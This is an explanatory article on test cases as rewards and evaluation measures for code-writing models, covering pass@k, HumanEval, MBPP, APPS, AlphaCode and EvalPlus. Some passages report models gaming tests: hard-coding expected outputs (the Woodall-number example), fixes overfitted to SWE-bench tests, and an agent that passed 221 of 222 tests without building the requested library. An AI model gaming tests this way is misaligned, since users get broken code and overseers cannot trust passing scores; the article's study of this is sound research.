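# Test Cases as Ground-Truth Rewards for Training and Evaluating Code-Writing Models

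## The setting: a policy, a reward computed by tests, and two sets of prompts

A code-writing language model takes a description of a programming problem and produces a program. Unlike an essay, a program can be checked by running it on inputs with known answers and comparing the results, which usually takes seconds and needs no human reader. Researchers began to grade language models this way in earnest in 2021, and soon afterwards they began to train models on the same signal. In training, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against test cases, and the training procedure makes programs like the ones that passed more likely. Both uses treat a pass as ground truth, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and much of the research on the subject deals with the consequences.

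Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. The *prompt*, x, is the problem given to the model, and the *completion*, a (for "action"), is the program or code change that the model produces. A language model picks each piece of its output partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different programs. Researchers therefore describe the model as a *policy*, π, a rule that gives each possible completion a probability for a given prompt. A *test case* is an input together with the output that a correct program returns for it. The *reward*, r(x, a), is a number that scores completion a on prompt x, computed here by running the test cases.

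For example, suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its two test cases check that the function returns 2 on [3, 1, 2] and 7 on [5, 9, 7]. Suppose also that the model only ever writes one of three programs. Program A sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is right for lists of odd length but wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle elements. Program B is correct for both odd and even lengths. Program C returns the first element of the list.

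### Expected return

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, a paper on choosing among several samples from a model, state the setting in a general form. Prompts come independently from some distribution. The researcher has a set of training prompts and can obtain the reward of completions on them. The paper's name for this score is the ground-truth or "oracle" reward, and in coding it amounts to having test cases for the training prompts. A separate set of prompts, with tests of its own, serves only to measure the finished policy. The goal is a policy with the highest *expected return*:

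$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,a)\,]$$

The inner average is the reward for one prompt, averaged over every completion the policy might write and weighted by each completion's probability. The outer average is over prompts. A real model has too many possible programs to compute this exactly, so researchers sample some completions per prompt, run them and average their rewards. Li and colleagues trained on 464 prompts from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and evaluated on 500 others. Their reward was 1 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. With this reward, J(π) is the probability that a sampled program passes, which benchmarks report as pass@1.

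Suppose the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Program | Probability | Output on [3, 1, 2] | Output on [5, 9, 7] | Reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: middle element after sorting | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | No |
| B: true median | 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| C: first element | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | No |

The expected return on this prompt is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The policy's *intended correctness*, the probability that it writes what the person who set the task wanted, is 0.3.

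Training on this reward improves intended correctness only slightly. Suppose the researcher samples many programs, keeps the ones that pass, and trains the model until it reproduces the kept programs in the same proportions in which they occurred. C disappears, A now has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and B has 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The expected return rises from 0.8 to 1, while intended correctness rises only from 0.3 to 0.375. Further training on this reward would not favor correct programs, since every program the policy now writes earns the same score. Even a policy that always wrote A, and so never produced a correct program, would have an expected return of 1.

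### Which scores the learner may see

The phrase "can obtain the reward" covers two arrangements. With *online* access, the learner can submit any new completion on a training prompt and get its score. This is realistic for code, where scoring a program means running it. With *offline* access, the learner has only a fixed set of records, each consisting of a prompt, a completion and its reward. If the records for the median task contained only copies of A and C, an offline learner would find out that A beats C but learn nothing about B, whereas an online learner whose policy sometimes writes B would get a score for it. Online access also provides scores for the new programs the model writes as training changes it, while a fixed set of records covers only programs that an earlier model wrote. Li and colleagues work offline by default, although they could generate as many scored samples as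 they liked from the original model.

Both arrangements apply only to the training prompts. Scoring completions on the evaluation prompts and acting on the result is not allowed, because it permits a search against the test set. Suppose a model solves some problem once in twenty attempts. If it may try a hundred times and submit any program that passes the tests, it will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The benchmark would then record near-certain success on a problem that the model gets wrong in 95% of single attempts. Some methods do use feedback from the environment at evaluation time, and Li and colleagues give Reflexion and LATS as examples. They consider that setting interesting but not comparable with their own, which seems right. A programmer who already has a good test suite for a new problem has good reason to search against it, but the resulting score measures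 the model and the suite together, and most new problems come without a suite.

Much language-model training uses *preference feedback* instead of scores. A judge picks the better of two completions for the same prompt, and the learner has to infer a reward function that would explain the choices. Tests score each completion on its own, so the learner doesn't have to infer a reward function, but a judge can consider qualities that the tests do not check, such as readability.

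### Two things called "held out"

Papers on code generation use "held out" for two separate precautions, and mixing them up leads to real confusion about what a result shows.

*Held-out prompts* are whole problems kept out of training. They test whether a policy generalises from the problems it trained on to new ones. *Hidden tests* are test cases for a problem that the model does see. The model may be given a few example cases, but its program is graded on others that it isn't shown. These test whether the program solves the problem or merely fits the visible examples. For the median task, a program could fit two visible examples with two lines, one returning 2 for [3, 1, 2] and the other returning 7 for [5, 9, 7]. A single hidden test, such as [8, 4, 6] → 6, is enough to show that it doesn't compute the median.

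Hidden tests and held-out problems cannot replace each other. A policy that has learned to copy the expected outputs of visible tests into its programs will get full marks on new problems if it is graded only on visible tests, since copying works there too. Hidden tests on the training problems would catch the copying, but they could not show whether a policy that doesn't copy had memorised solutions to those problems.

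*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a training method from Meta, uses both. The model gets up to three attempts at a competitive-programming problem, and after each failed attempt it sees the results of a small public test set. Once the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the reward is +1 if every public and private test passes and −1 if any fails, with a small penalty along the way for responses that contain no valid code. The private set guards against copying, since feedback from the public tests includes expected outputs that the model could paste into its next attempt. Running only the public tests after each attempt also saves time, because a full suite can be slow. A separate 117 problems are used to choose between versions of the model, and another 165 are used for the final measurement. The paper calls its private tests "held-out", but on the training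 problems they help determine the reward that changes the policy. The model never reads these tests, but over thousands of updates it can still drift towards errors they fail to catch.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) instead uses only public tests for the reward and feedback, and counts a program as correct only if it also passes the private tests. For LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, it randomly assigns half of each problem's test cases to the public set. For the MBPP exercises, the public set is the three checks printed in the prompt. The gap between the reward and the final score then directly shows how often incorrect programs pass the public tests.

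That distance can be large even when nobody has tuned a program to the visible tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports on fixes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for problems in real software projects. For 229 problems, the first version of the fix passed a set of machine-written tests, but 50 of those fixes (21.8%) failed either the benchmark's hidden tests or the project's existing tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Weak tests and weak fixes both contribute to these failures, and the percentages alone don't show how much is due to each.

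### Full marks or partial credit

The reward so far has been all or nothing. An obvious alternative is the fraction of tests passed. If a problem has K tests and s_k(a) is 1 when completion a passes test k and 0 otherwise, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{all}}(x,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every } s_k(a)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{frac}}(x,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(a)$$

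Partial credit is meant to let the policy learn from hard problems. Many current training methods sample a group of completions for the same prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. Without partial credit, if all the completions fail, they all score 0 and the policy gets no training signal. Scoring each completion by the fraction of tests it passes usually gives them different scores.

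The fraction of tests passed does not reliably rank programs in the right order. If we add a third test to the median task, [4, 1, 3, 2] → 2.5, program A passes two of the three tests and gets 0.67, which seems fair for a program one step away from correct. But a program D that returns the last element of the unsorted list also gets 0.67. It fails the new test but passes both original tests, because the last elements of those two lists happen to be their medians.

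*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards under otherwise identical conditions, using three base models and two training algorithms. In the main configuration, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. After training, the model in that configuration solved 40.9% of held-out problems on a single attempt with partial credit and 40.6% with all-or-nothing. With sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% with all-or-nothing. Another model, Qwen3-4B, did better with all-or-nothing even on single attempts, solving 46.4% compared with 44.2% with partial credit.

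Their explanation is the ordering problem. In one task, each cell of a grid has to become the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the cells together and then divided by each one, which meant arithmetic on enormous integers, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. A program with a more promising method but a logical slip passed fewer, so training pushed the policy towards brute force, which was a dead end. To see how common this was, the researchers took 392 tasks on which no sampled program passed every test and had a strong language model sort the failures into near misses and wrong approaches. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of those the best-scoring wrong approach beat the best-scoring near miss. The sorting depends on a language model's judgement, and the trained models had only four to seven billion parameters,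 so I would not assume the result holds for every kind of training.

### Where the word "oracle" comes from

Software testers used the word *oracle* long before machine-learning researchers applied it to rewards. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces it to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Three years later Howden described a test oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", in a passage that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on the site DevelopSense. It could be as simple as a table of values worked out by hand. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting an oracle, since somebody or something has to know what the program should have done. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs examined cases where nobody can practically determine the right output. Even then, a tester can often spot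 a wrong one, such as a cosine of 4.2, which is impossible for any angle.

An oracle in this tradition can be wrong. Barr and colleagues reserve the term "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. The phrase "ground-truth or oracle reward" combines two ideas that they distinguish.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) distinguishes correctness on a single test from correctness overall, where "correct" refers to an ideal specification that the written requirements may not capture. In the median task, both expected outputs are right, so the oracle makes no mistake on either test. The incorrect Program A passes because neither list has an even length.

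Adding more tests cannot guarantee that a passing program is correct, unless the function has finitely many possible inputs and the tests cover them all. If we add a line to a correct program that returns a wrong value for one list outside the test set, the altered program is wrong but still passes every test. There are infinitely many such lists, so infinitely many wrong programs pass. More tests still help a lot in practice, because tests used for training only need to catch the wrong programs that a model is likely to write.

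### False positives and false negatives

An incorrect completion that passes the tests is a *false positive*, and a correct completion that fails them is a *false negative*. Testers who treat finding a bug as the "positive" result use these two terms the other way round. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, avoids this ambiguity by calling the first a miss and the second a false alarm.

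Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, define the false-positive rate ρ⁺ as the probability that an incorrect completion earns the reward, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ as the probability that a correct one does not. If q is the policy's intended correctness on a prompt, then with an all-or-nothing reward the expected return there is

$$J = q\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-q)\,\rho^+$$

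In the median example q is 0.3 and ρ⁻ is 0. Incorrect programs have a total probability of 0.7, and A, the only one that passes, accounts for 0.5 of it. So ρ⁺ is 5/7, or about 71%, and the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.8 as before. After the round of training described earlier, C is gone and A is the only incorrect program left, so ρ⁺ is 100%. The two tests are the same, but their error rate went up because the policy stopped writing the wrong programs that they catch. An error rate measured on one model's output may therefore be a poor guide to the same tests' error rate later in training, and Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all the published rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

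Real test suites often have few tests per task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP averages 3.1 tests per task, against 105.4 in an extended suite called MBPP+. Zhang trained small models on the same 250 tasks with one suite or the other as the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, because a wrong program that passes them is rewarded every time it appears. But after 400 training steps, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, which is some reassurance for short training runs with models of this size. The extended suite is evidently not ground truth either, since Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that MBPP+ had failed and confirmed a genuine error in just under half (47.57%, weighted by how often each program occurred).

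Official suites with many more tests also accept some faulty submissions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the coding agent Codex searched for inputs that would break 20,375 submissions accepted by official suites, and it found 589 faulty ones. Five agents together found at least 906. Both figures are lower bounds, since failing to find a breaking input does not prove that none exists.

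False negatives tend to come from tests that demand too much. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and fails a program for returning 1.3334, even though the application doesn't need more precision. In the median task, a tester might follow the convention that the median of an even-length list is the lower of its two middle elements. They would write [4, 1, 3, 2] → 2, and Program B would fail for returning 2.5. Attempts to strengthen a suite can easily add false negatives. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and failed the reference solution.

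Accurate tests sometimes fail to measure what the person wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. The 222 tests interacted with a demonstration page, because a component has visible behaviour only when a page uses it. The original table passed all of them. One agent, which could run the tests as it worked, passed 221 but put everything into a single 1,758-line application file instead of building a library.

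## 2021 to 2023: unit tests become the measure of generated code

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded a generated program by comparing its text with a *reference solution*, an existing program for the same task. They usually used BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation. BLEU counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or symbols) that the generated text shares with the reference and takes a weighted average of the matches (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*).

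This works badly for code, because a one-character change can ruin a program, and two programs that behave identically may have almost no text in common. Suppose the task is to return the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list x, and the reference solution is `return max(x) - min(x)`. A model that writes `return max(x) + min(x)` has got it wrong, yet seven of the nine pairs of adjacent symbols in its program also occur in the reference. Another model sorts the list and subtracts the first element from the last:

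```
values = sorted(x)
return values[-1] - values[0]
```

This program is correct, but only 2 of its 16 pairs occur in the reference.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) checked whether real model output has the same problem. They used a model called Codex, which came before the coding agent that now has this name. They ran Codex's programs against tests, computed each program's BLEU score against the reference, and plotted the scores of passing and failing programs for four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, so no BLEU cut-off would have separated them. Some of the programs counted as right may have passed the tests despite being wrong.

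Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in the Google paper *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, also found little correlation between the average BLEU score on a task and the share of sampled programs that solved it. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that BLEU could even rank a weaker model above a stronger one. On competition problems, GPT-2 0.1B scored 30.2 on BLEU and the much larger GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 29.3, although GPT-Neo solved nearly three times as many problems across the whole benchmark (1.12% against 0.40%). GPT-Neo's BLEU score was also higher on competition problems, none of which it solved, than on introductory ones.

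Some researchers tried to improve BLEU rather than replace it. CodeBLEU, for example, also compares the syntactic structure of the generated and reference programs and how data flows through their variables. It agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU did, but it still measures resemblance to a reference. Tests measure behaviour, and Chen and colleagues point out that programmers already judge code this way, since most projects accept new code only when it passes their tests. Researchers translating pseudocode into programs had already used tests for grading in 2019, but in 2021 three public datasets made this practical for anyone with a language model.

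### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 974 | 10,000 |
| Where they came from | Written by hand for the benchmark | Crowd workers | Contest and practice websites |
| Problems for training | None | 374 | 5,000 |
| Problems for the final test | 164 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Average tests per test problem | 7.7 | 3 | 21.2 |
| Tests the model can see | Examples in most descriptions | All three | Examples in the description |

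The Codex paper introduced *HumanEval*, a set of problems that each give the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model has to write the rest. A single sample from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9 on a problem that asks for a list with every number increased by 1, 0.17 on one that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005 on one that asks for a function to undo a given scrambling of a string. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for source code, where most existing problems already had solutions. They also built a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the programs, because nobody had checked whether the generated code could harm the machine.

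The Google paper introduced *MBPP* (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowd workers each wrote a one-sentence problem, a solution and three tests. Austin and colleagues used 10 problems as worked examples in the prompt, 374 for fine-tuning, 90 for validation and 500 for the final test. (The 374 and the 90 add up to the 464 training prompts of *Q-Probe*.) The prompt included the same three tests that were used to check the model's program, so MBPP in this form had held-out prompts but no hidden tests.

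That arrangement makes it easy for a model to copy answers from the tests, and the Google team saw some copying. One problem asks for a program that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. The correct outputs in the three tests are True for 383 and False for 254 and 200, and the model's program only checked whether the input was 383. Such cases were rare. The largest model solved 55.2% of the problems with one of the three tests in the prompt and 58.4% with all three, so seeing the other two helped little. Models in 2021 had also not been trained with a reward they could earn by copying.

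The short descriptions also caused the opposite error, in which tests reject reasonable programs. "Count the number of squares in a rectangle" can mean several things, and a program that follows one sensible reading fails if the tests assume another. Austin and colleagues clarified descriptions and corrected tests by hand in part of the dataset. On 100 problems for which they had both versions, the largest model's solve rate rose from 63% to 79% after the edits. Clearer wording also makes a problem easier, so false negatives don't account for the whole increase.

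*APPS* is much larger and harder. Its problems come from sites such as Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and their descriptions average 293 words. Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores, "strict accuracy" and the "test case average", which correspond to the all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards of the previous section. GPT-Neo scored 1.12% on strict accuracy and 10.15% on the test case average. Hendrycks and colleagues included the test case average because strict accuracy was so low that it might hide progress. Chen and colleagues dropped the test case average when they ran Codex on APPS.

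Scores from this period are now only of historical interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that the leading models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining errors are due to flaws in the datasets. But HumanEval was still the benchmark used most often in the studies that *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) reviewed.

### Estimating pass@k

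A language model can write many programs for the same problem, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k of them passes all the tests. If each independent sample passes with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows p, so pass@k has to come from samples. The direct method is to draw k programs and record 1 if any of them passes and 0 otherwise. This gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and calculate

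$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The formula comes from counting groups. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose a group of k programs out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these groups contain only programs from the n − c that failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups in which every program fails, and 1 minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. Any k of the n programs are k independent samples from the model, so the formula is equivalent to applying the direct method to every possible group and averaging the results. It has the same expected value as the direct method, with much less noise.

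The algebra confirms this. Write q for 1 − p and m for n − k. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so it equals j with probability $\binom{n}{j}p^j q^{n-j}$. Multiplying out the factorials shows that

$$\binom{n}{j}\binom{n-j}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}=\binom{m}{j}$$

and the expected value of the fraction is therefore

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\,p^j q^{\,k+m-j}=q^k\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\,p^j q^{\,m-j}=q^k$$

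The last sum adds every probability of a binomial distribution with m trials, so it equals 1. The expected value of the estimate is therefore exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which means the estimator is *unbiased*.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs and 21 ways to choose 5 of the 7 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

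Putting the observed pass rate, 3/10, into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.832. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the calculation treats the five programs as draws *with replacement*. The same failed program can be drawn twice, which uses up an attempt without trying a new program.

If each program passes with probability 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. In a sample of two programs, neither passes with probability 0.25, exactly one passes with probability 0.5, and both pass with probability 0.25. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625, so it underestimates pass@2. This bias shrinks as the number of samples n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some of it remained even when n was more than five times k. Two laboratories using the shortcut could therefore get different scores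 for the same model just because one drew more samples.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its problems. It can't be calculated from the benchmark's average pass@1, because problems differ so much in difficulty. For Codex, the result of that calculation would be far off.

### Codex, and selection by an oracle

The largest version of Codex had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. GPT-J, an open model half its size, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3, whose training had not focused on code, solved none. With 100 samples per problem Codex solved 70.2%, the figure in the paper's abstract. (The detailed results give 72.3%.)

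On nearly three problems in ten, Codex wrote a passing program so rarely that a hundred attempts usually produced none. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, a hundred attempts at each would have solved practically all of them.

The 70.2% figure is a pass@100 score, so Codex "solves" that share of the problems only if someone always picks a correct program from the hundred when there is one. Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle that knows the tests chooses among the k programs. A programmer who asks for a new function usually has no such tests and wants one program rather than a hundred.

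The paper measures how much the oracle contributes, using Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and selection by the tests. The researchers also tried selecting without the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token (tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). This solved 44.5%, so it captured about a sixth of the improvement that the oracle made possible. pass@k is therefore best read as an upper limit for any method that samples k programs and must choose among them without seeing the tests.

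*Temperature*, which controls how random a model's sampling is, also complicates comparisons between values of k. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts are more useful when they differ from each other. Changing the temperature changes the probability of each completion, and therefore the policy. When a paper reports a model's best pass@1 and best pass@100, the two scores may come from different policies, and a user has to choose one.

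pass@k also depends on sampling being cheap. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that drawing 10 to 20 independent versions of a short function costs little, whereas tasks that involve many steps in a large codebase, such as those in SWE-bench, are expensive to run even once.

### AlphaCode's limit on submissions

The central problem for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, became identifying a correct program among the many it sampled. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, drew up to a million programs per problem. At that scale, pass@k has little to do with what a contestant could achieve. Contestants do learn whether a program passed the hidden tests, but they lose points for every wrong submission and don't submit anywhere near a million programs.

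They therefore scored the system with *n@k*, the percentage of problems it solves when it may generate k programs but submit only n of them to the hidden tests. The system can use any method to choose the n submissions, but only information that a contestant would have, such as the example tests in the problem description. The limit on submissions imitates the contest's penalty for wrong submissions and rules out the kind of search against the test set described in the previous section. pass@k is the special case in which n equals k.

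AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the example tests, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A separate model then generated more test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, on the theory that correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

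The pass@k formula gives the effect of filtering. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 20 of them pass the example tests, and 4 of those 20 are correct. Ten submissions picked at random from all 1,000 include a correct program only about 4% of the time. Ten picked at random from the 20 that passed are all incorrect with probability $\binom{16}{10}/\binom{20}{10}$ = 8,008/184,756, so they include a correct one about 96% of the time, even though the model and its programs are the same. If all 1,000 programs could be submitted, the problem would count as solved even without filtering, and the score would not measure the system's ability to choose among them.

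AlphaCode's best single model, allowed ten submissions per problem, solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples for each and 29.6% of the test problems with 100,000. The team also entered its programs in simulated versions of ten recent Codeforces contests, where the site's judging system graded them. AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Removing the ten-submission limit, while still counting the contest's penalties, improved this only to 48.8% and raised the average number of submissions per solved problem from 2.4 to 28.8.

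### Splitting the data by date

Results on held-out prompts mean little if the model has already seen their solutions, a problem known as *contamination*. Contestants often publish their programs after a contest, and contest problems resemble each other, so a random split may put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

Li and colleagues instead split the problems in their dataset, CodeContests, by date. All the training data, including the general code from GitHub, was public by 14 July 2021. The 117 validation problems appeared between 15 July and 20 September, and the 165 test problems appeared after that. AlphaCode could learn from anything a human contestant might have studied before the contest, but not from solutions published afterward. The validation and test sets in *RLEF*, discussed in the previous section, are the same sizes.

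To check that splitting by date made a difference, they ran one solution from each training problem, unchanged, on the validation problems. Together, these solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems under a random split and none under the split by date. Models at the time were solving roughly 1% to 5% of the problems in earlier contest datasets, so copying old solutions could have produced a score that seemed respectable.

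A split by date keeps test problems out of the training data only for models whose data ends before the split date. The CodeContests test problems have been public since 2021, so the training data of a model trained on web pages from 2023 may well include them. The same is true of HumanEval, whose hand-written problems were new only when they were released. LiveCodeBench addresses this by continually adding recent problems with their release dates, so testers can pick ones newer than the model.

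### The first checks on the tests

All of these scores count a program as correct if it passes the tests, but the teams that built the datasets knew that incorrect programs could pass. Austin and colleagues found an example in an MBPP problem that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The character occurs at most twice in each of the three tests, so a program that removes every occurrence also passes. Every passing program that their best model wrote did this.

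They then wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model had 80 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed. The model solved 33 of the 50 problems under the original tests and 29 under the harder ones, a drop of about 12%. The share of passing programs that were wrong could be different, because a problem that stayed solved could also have many wrong programs that had passed the original tests.

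Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked the programs GPT-Neo wrote that passed all tests on the APPS problems with the fewest tests. Of the 12 passing programs on problems with two tests, 8 were wrong. Of the 6 on problems with three tests, 1 was wrong. Yet they reported a false-positive rate below 1% for both groups and concluded that there was little noise. For the problems with two tests, they calculated the rate as 8/(890 − 4) ≈ 0.9%.

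Both 0.9% and 67% are correct, but they are different probabilities. Of 890 programs, 4 were right and 886 were wrong, and 8 of the wrong ones passed. The probability that a wrong program passes, called ρ⁺ in the previous section, is therefore 0.9%, while the probability that a passing program is wrong is 67% (8 out of 12). When nearly everything a model writes is wrong, more wrong programs than right ones can pass even if ρ⁺ is tiny. It is hard to agree that the noise was negligible, because it tripled GPT-Neo's score on these problems from 0.45% to 1.35% (12/890).

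In a broader check, Li and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had "solved" and inspected one passing program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
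| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The raw CodeContests data was poor partly because Codeforces doesn't display its longer tests in full, so nobody could download them. The team therefore generated new tests by *mutation*, in which a program slightly changes an existing input, for instance by adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters in a string. The new inputs had no known answers, so the team ran 30 correct human solutions on each one and kept the test only if all 30 gave the same output. They did this for each problem until they had 200 new tests or had used 10 hours of processor time.

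They also removed validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program that always printed YES might otherwise have passed a yes-or-no problem. The mutated tests and the filtering cut the share of wrong programs from 62% to 4%. The sample had only 50 programs, so 4% means two wrong ones, and the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. Even at 14%, the improvement would be large.

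Mutation helped less with slow programs, probably because small changes to an input don't make it much longer. In the final dataset, 42% of the inspected programs gave right answers but would have exceeded the contest's limits on time or memory. Contest problems often have an obvious slow solution and a clever fast one, so tests that accept slow programs can pass one without the efficient algorithm the problem was meant to test.

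The team also had to accept some false negatives. About a quarter of the validation problems allow more than one correct output, for example any sequence that meets certain conditions. Their grader accepted only the output that most human solutions gave, so it could fail correct programs. They tried accepting any output that some human solution had produced, but this let through significantly more wrong programs.

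### Why heavy sampling inflates the figures

AlphaCode's check found that 30% of the passing HumanEval programs from a small model, given 200 attempts at each problem, were wrong. The rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, so it does not apply to passing HumanEval programs in general.

In a hypothetical benchmark, half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 50% of the model's programs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass the tests. On hard problems, none are correct and 0.1% are wrong but pass. With one sample per problem, nearly all the passing programs come from easy problems, and about 2% of all passing programs are wrong.

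With 10,000 attempts at each problem, the model "solves" all the easy problems and almost certainly all the hard ones, since a one-in-a-thousand fluke will occur about ten times per hard problem. If an inspector picks one passing program per problem, about 2% of those for the easy problems are wrong, as are all of those for the hard problems. The overall share of wrong programs rises from 2% to about 51%, even though the model and the tests haven't changed, because heavy sampling adds problems that the model can "solve" only by accident.

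For the same reason, the rows of AlphaCode's table are not directly comparable. APPS had 50 times as many samples per problem as HumanEval, and its problems are harder, so some of the difference between APPS's 60% and HumanEval's 30% is not due to test quality. The 4% for the final CodeContests is even more impressive because that dataset had the most samples.

More samples don't always make a score less trustworthy, because they also give a model more chances to write a correct program. For a strong model, this can be the larger effect. When a later team added many more tests to HumanEval, ChatGPT's score with one sample per problem fell from 69.4% to 62.5%. With 100 samples, it fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because for most problems at least one of the 100 programs passed the stricter tests.

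### EvalPlus: the same problems with 80 times more tests

Those extra tests came from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EvalPlus, a system for adding tests to existing benchmarks. One of its examples is a HumanEval problem whose solution must return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements but then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The program passed HumanEval's tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order, but it returned them in the wrong order when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

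EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, then asks it for difficult new inputs, which yields around 30 per problem. Asking ChatGPT for thousands more would be slow and expensive, so a conventional program mutates these inputs according to their type, for example by changing a number by 1 or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus then runs the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also specified which inputs are valid, so that no program would fail for mishandling an input the task rules out. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

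They tested 26 models, and almost all of them scored lower. The largest drops were 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in pass@100, both as percentages of the original score. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, fell from 88.4% to 76.2% when scored on its single most likely answer to each problem.

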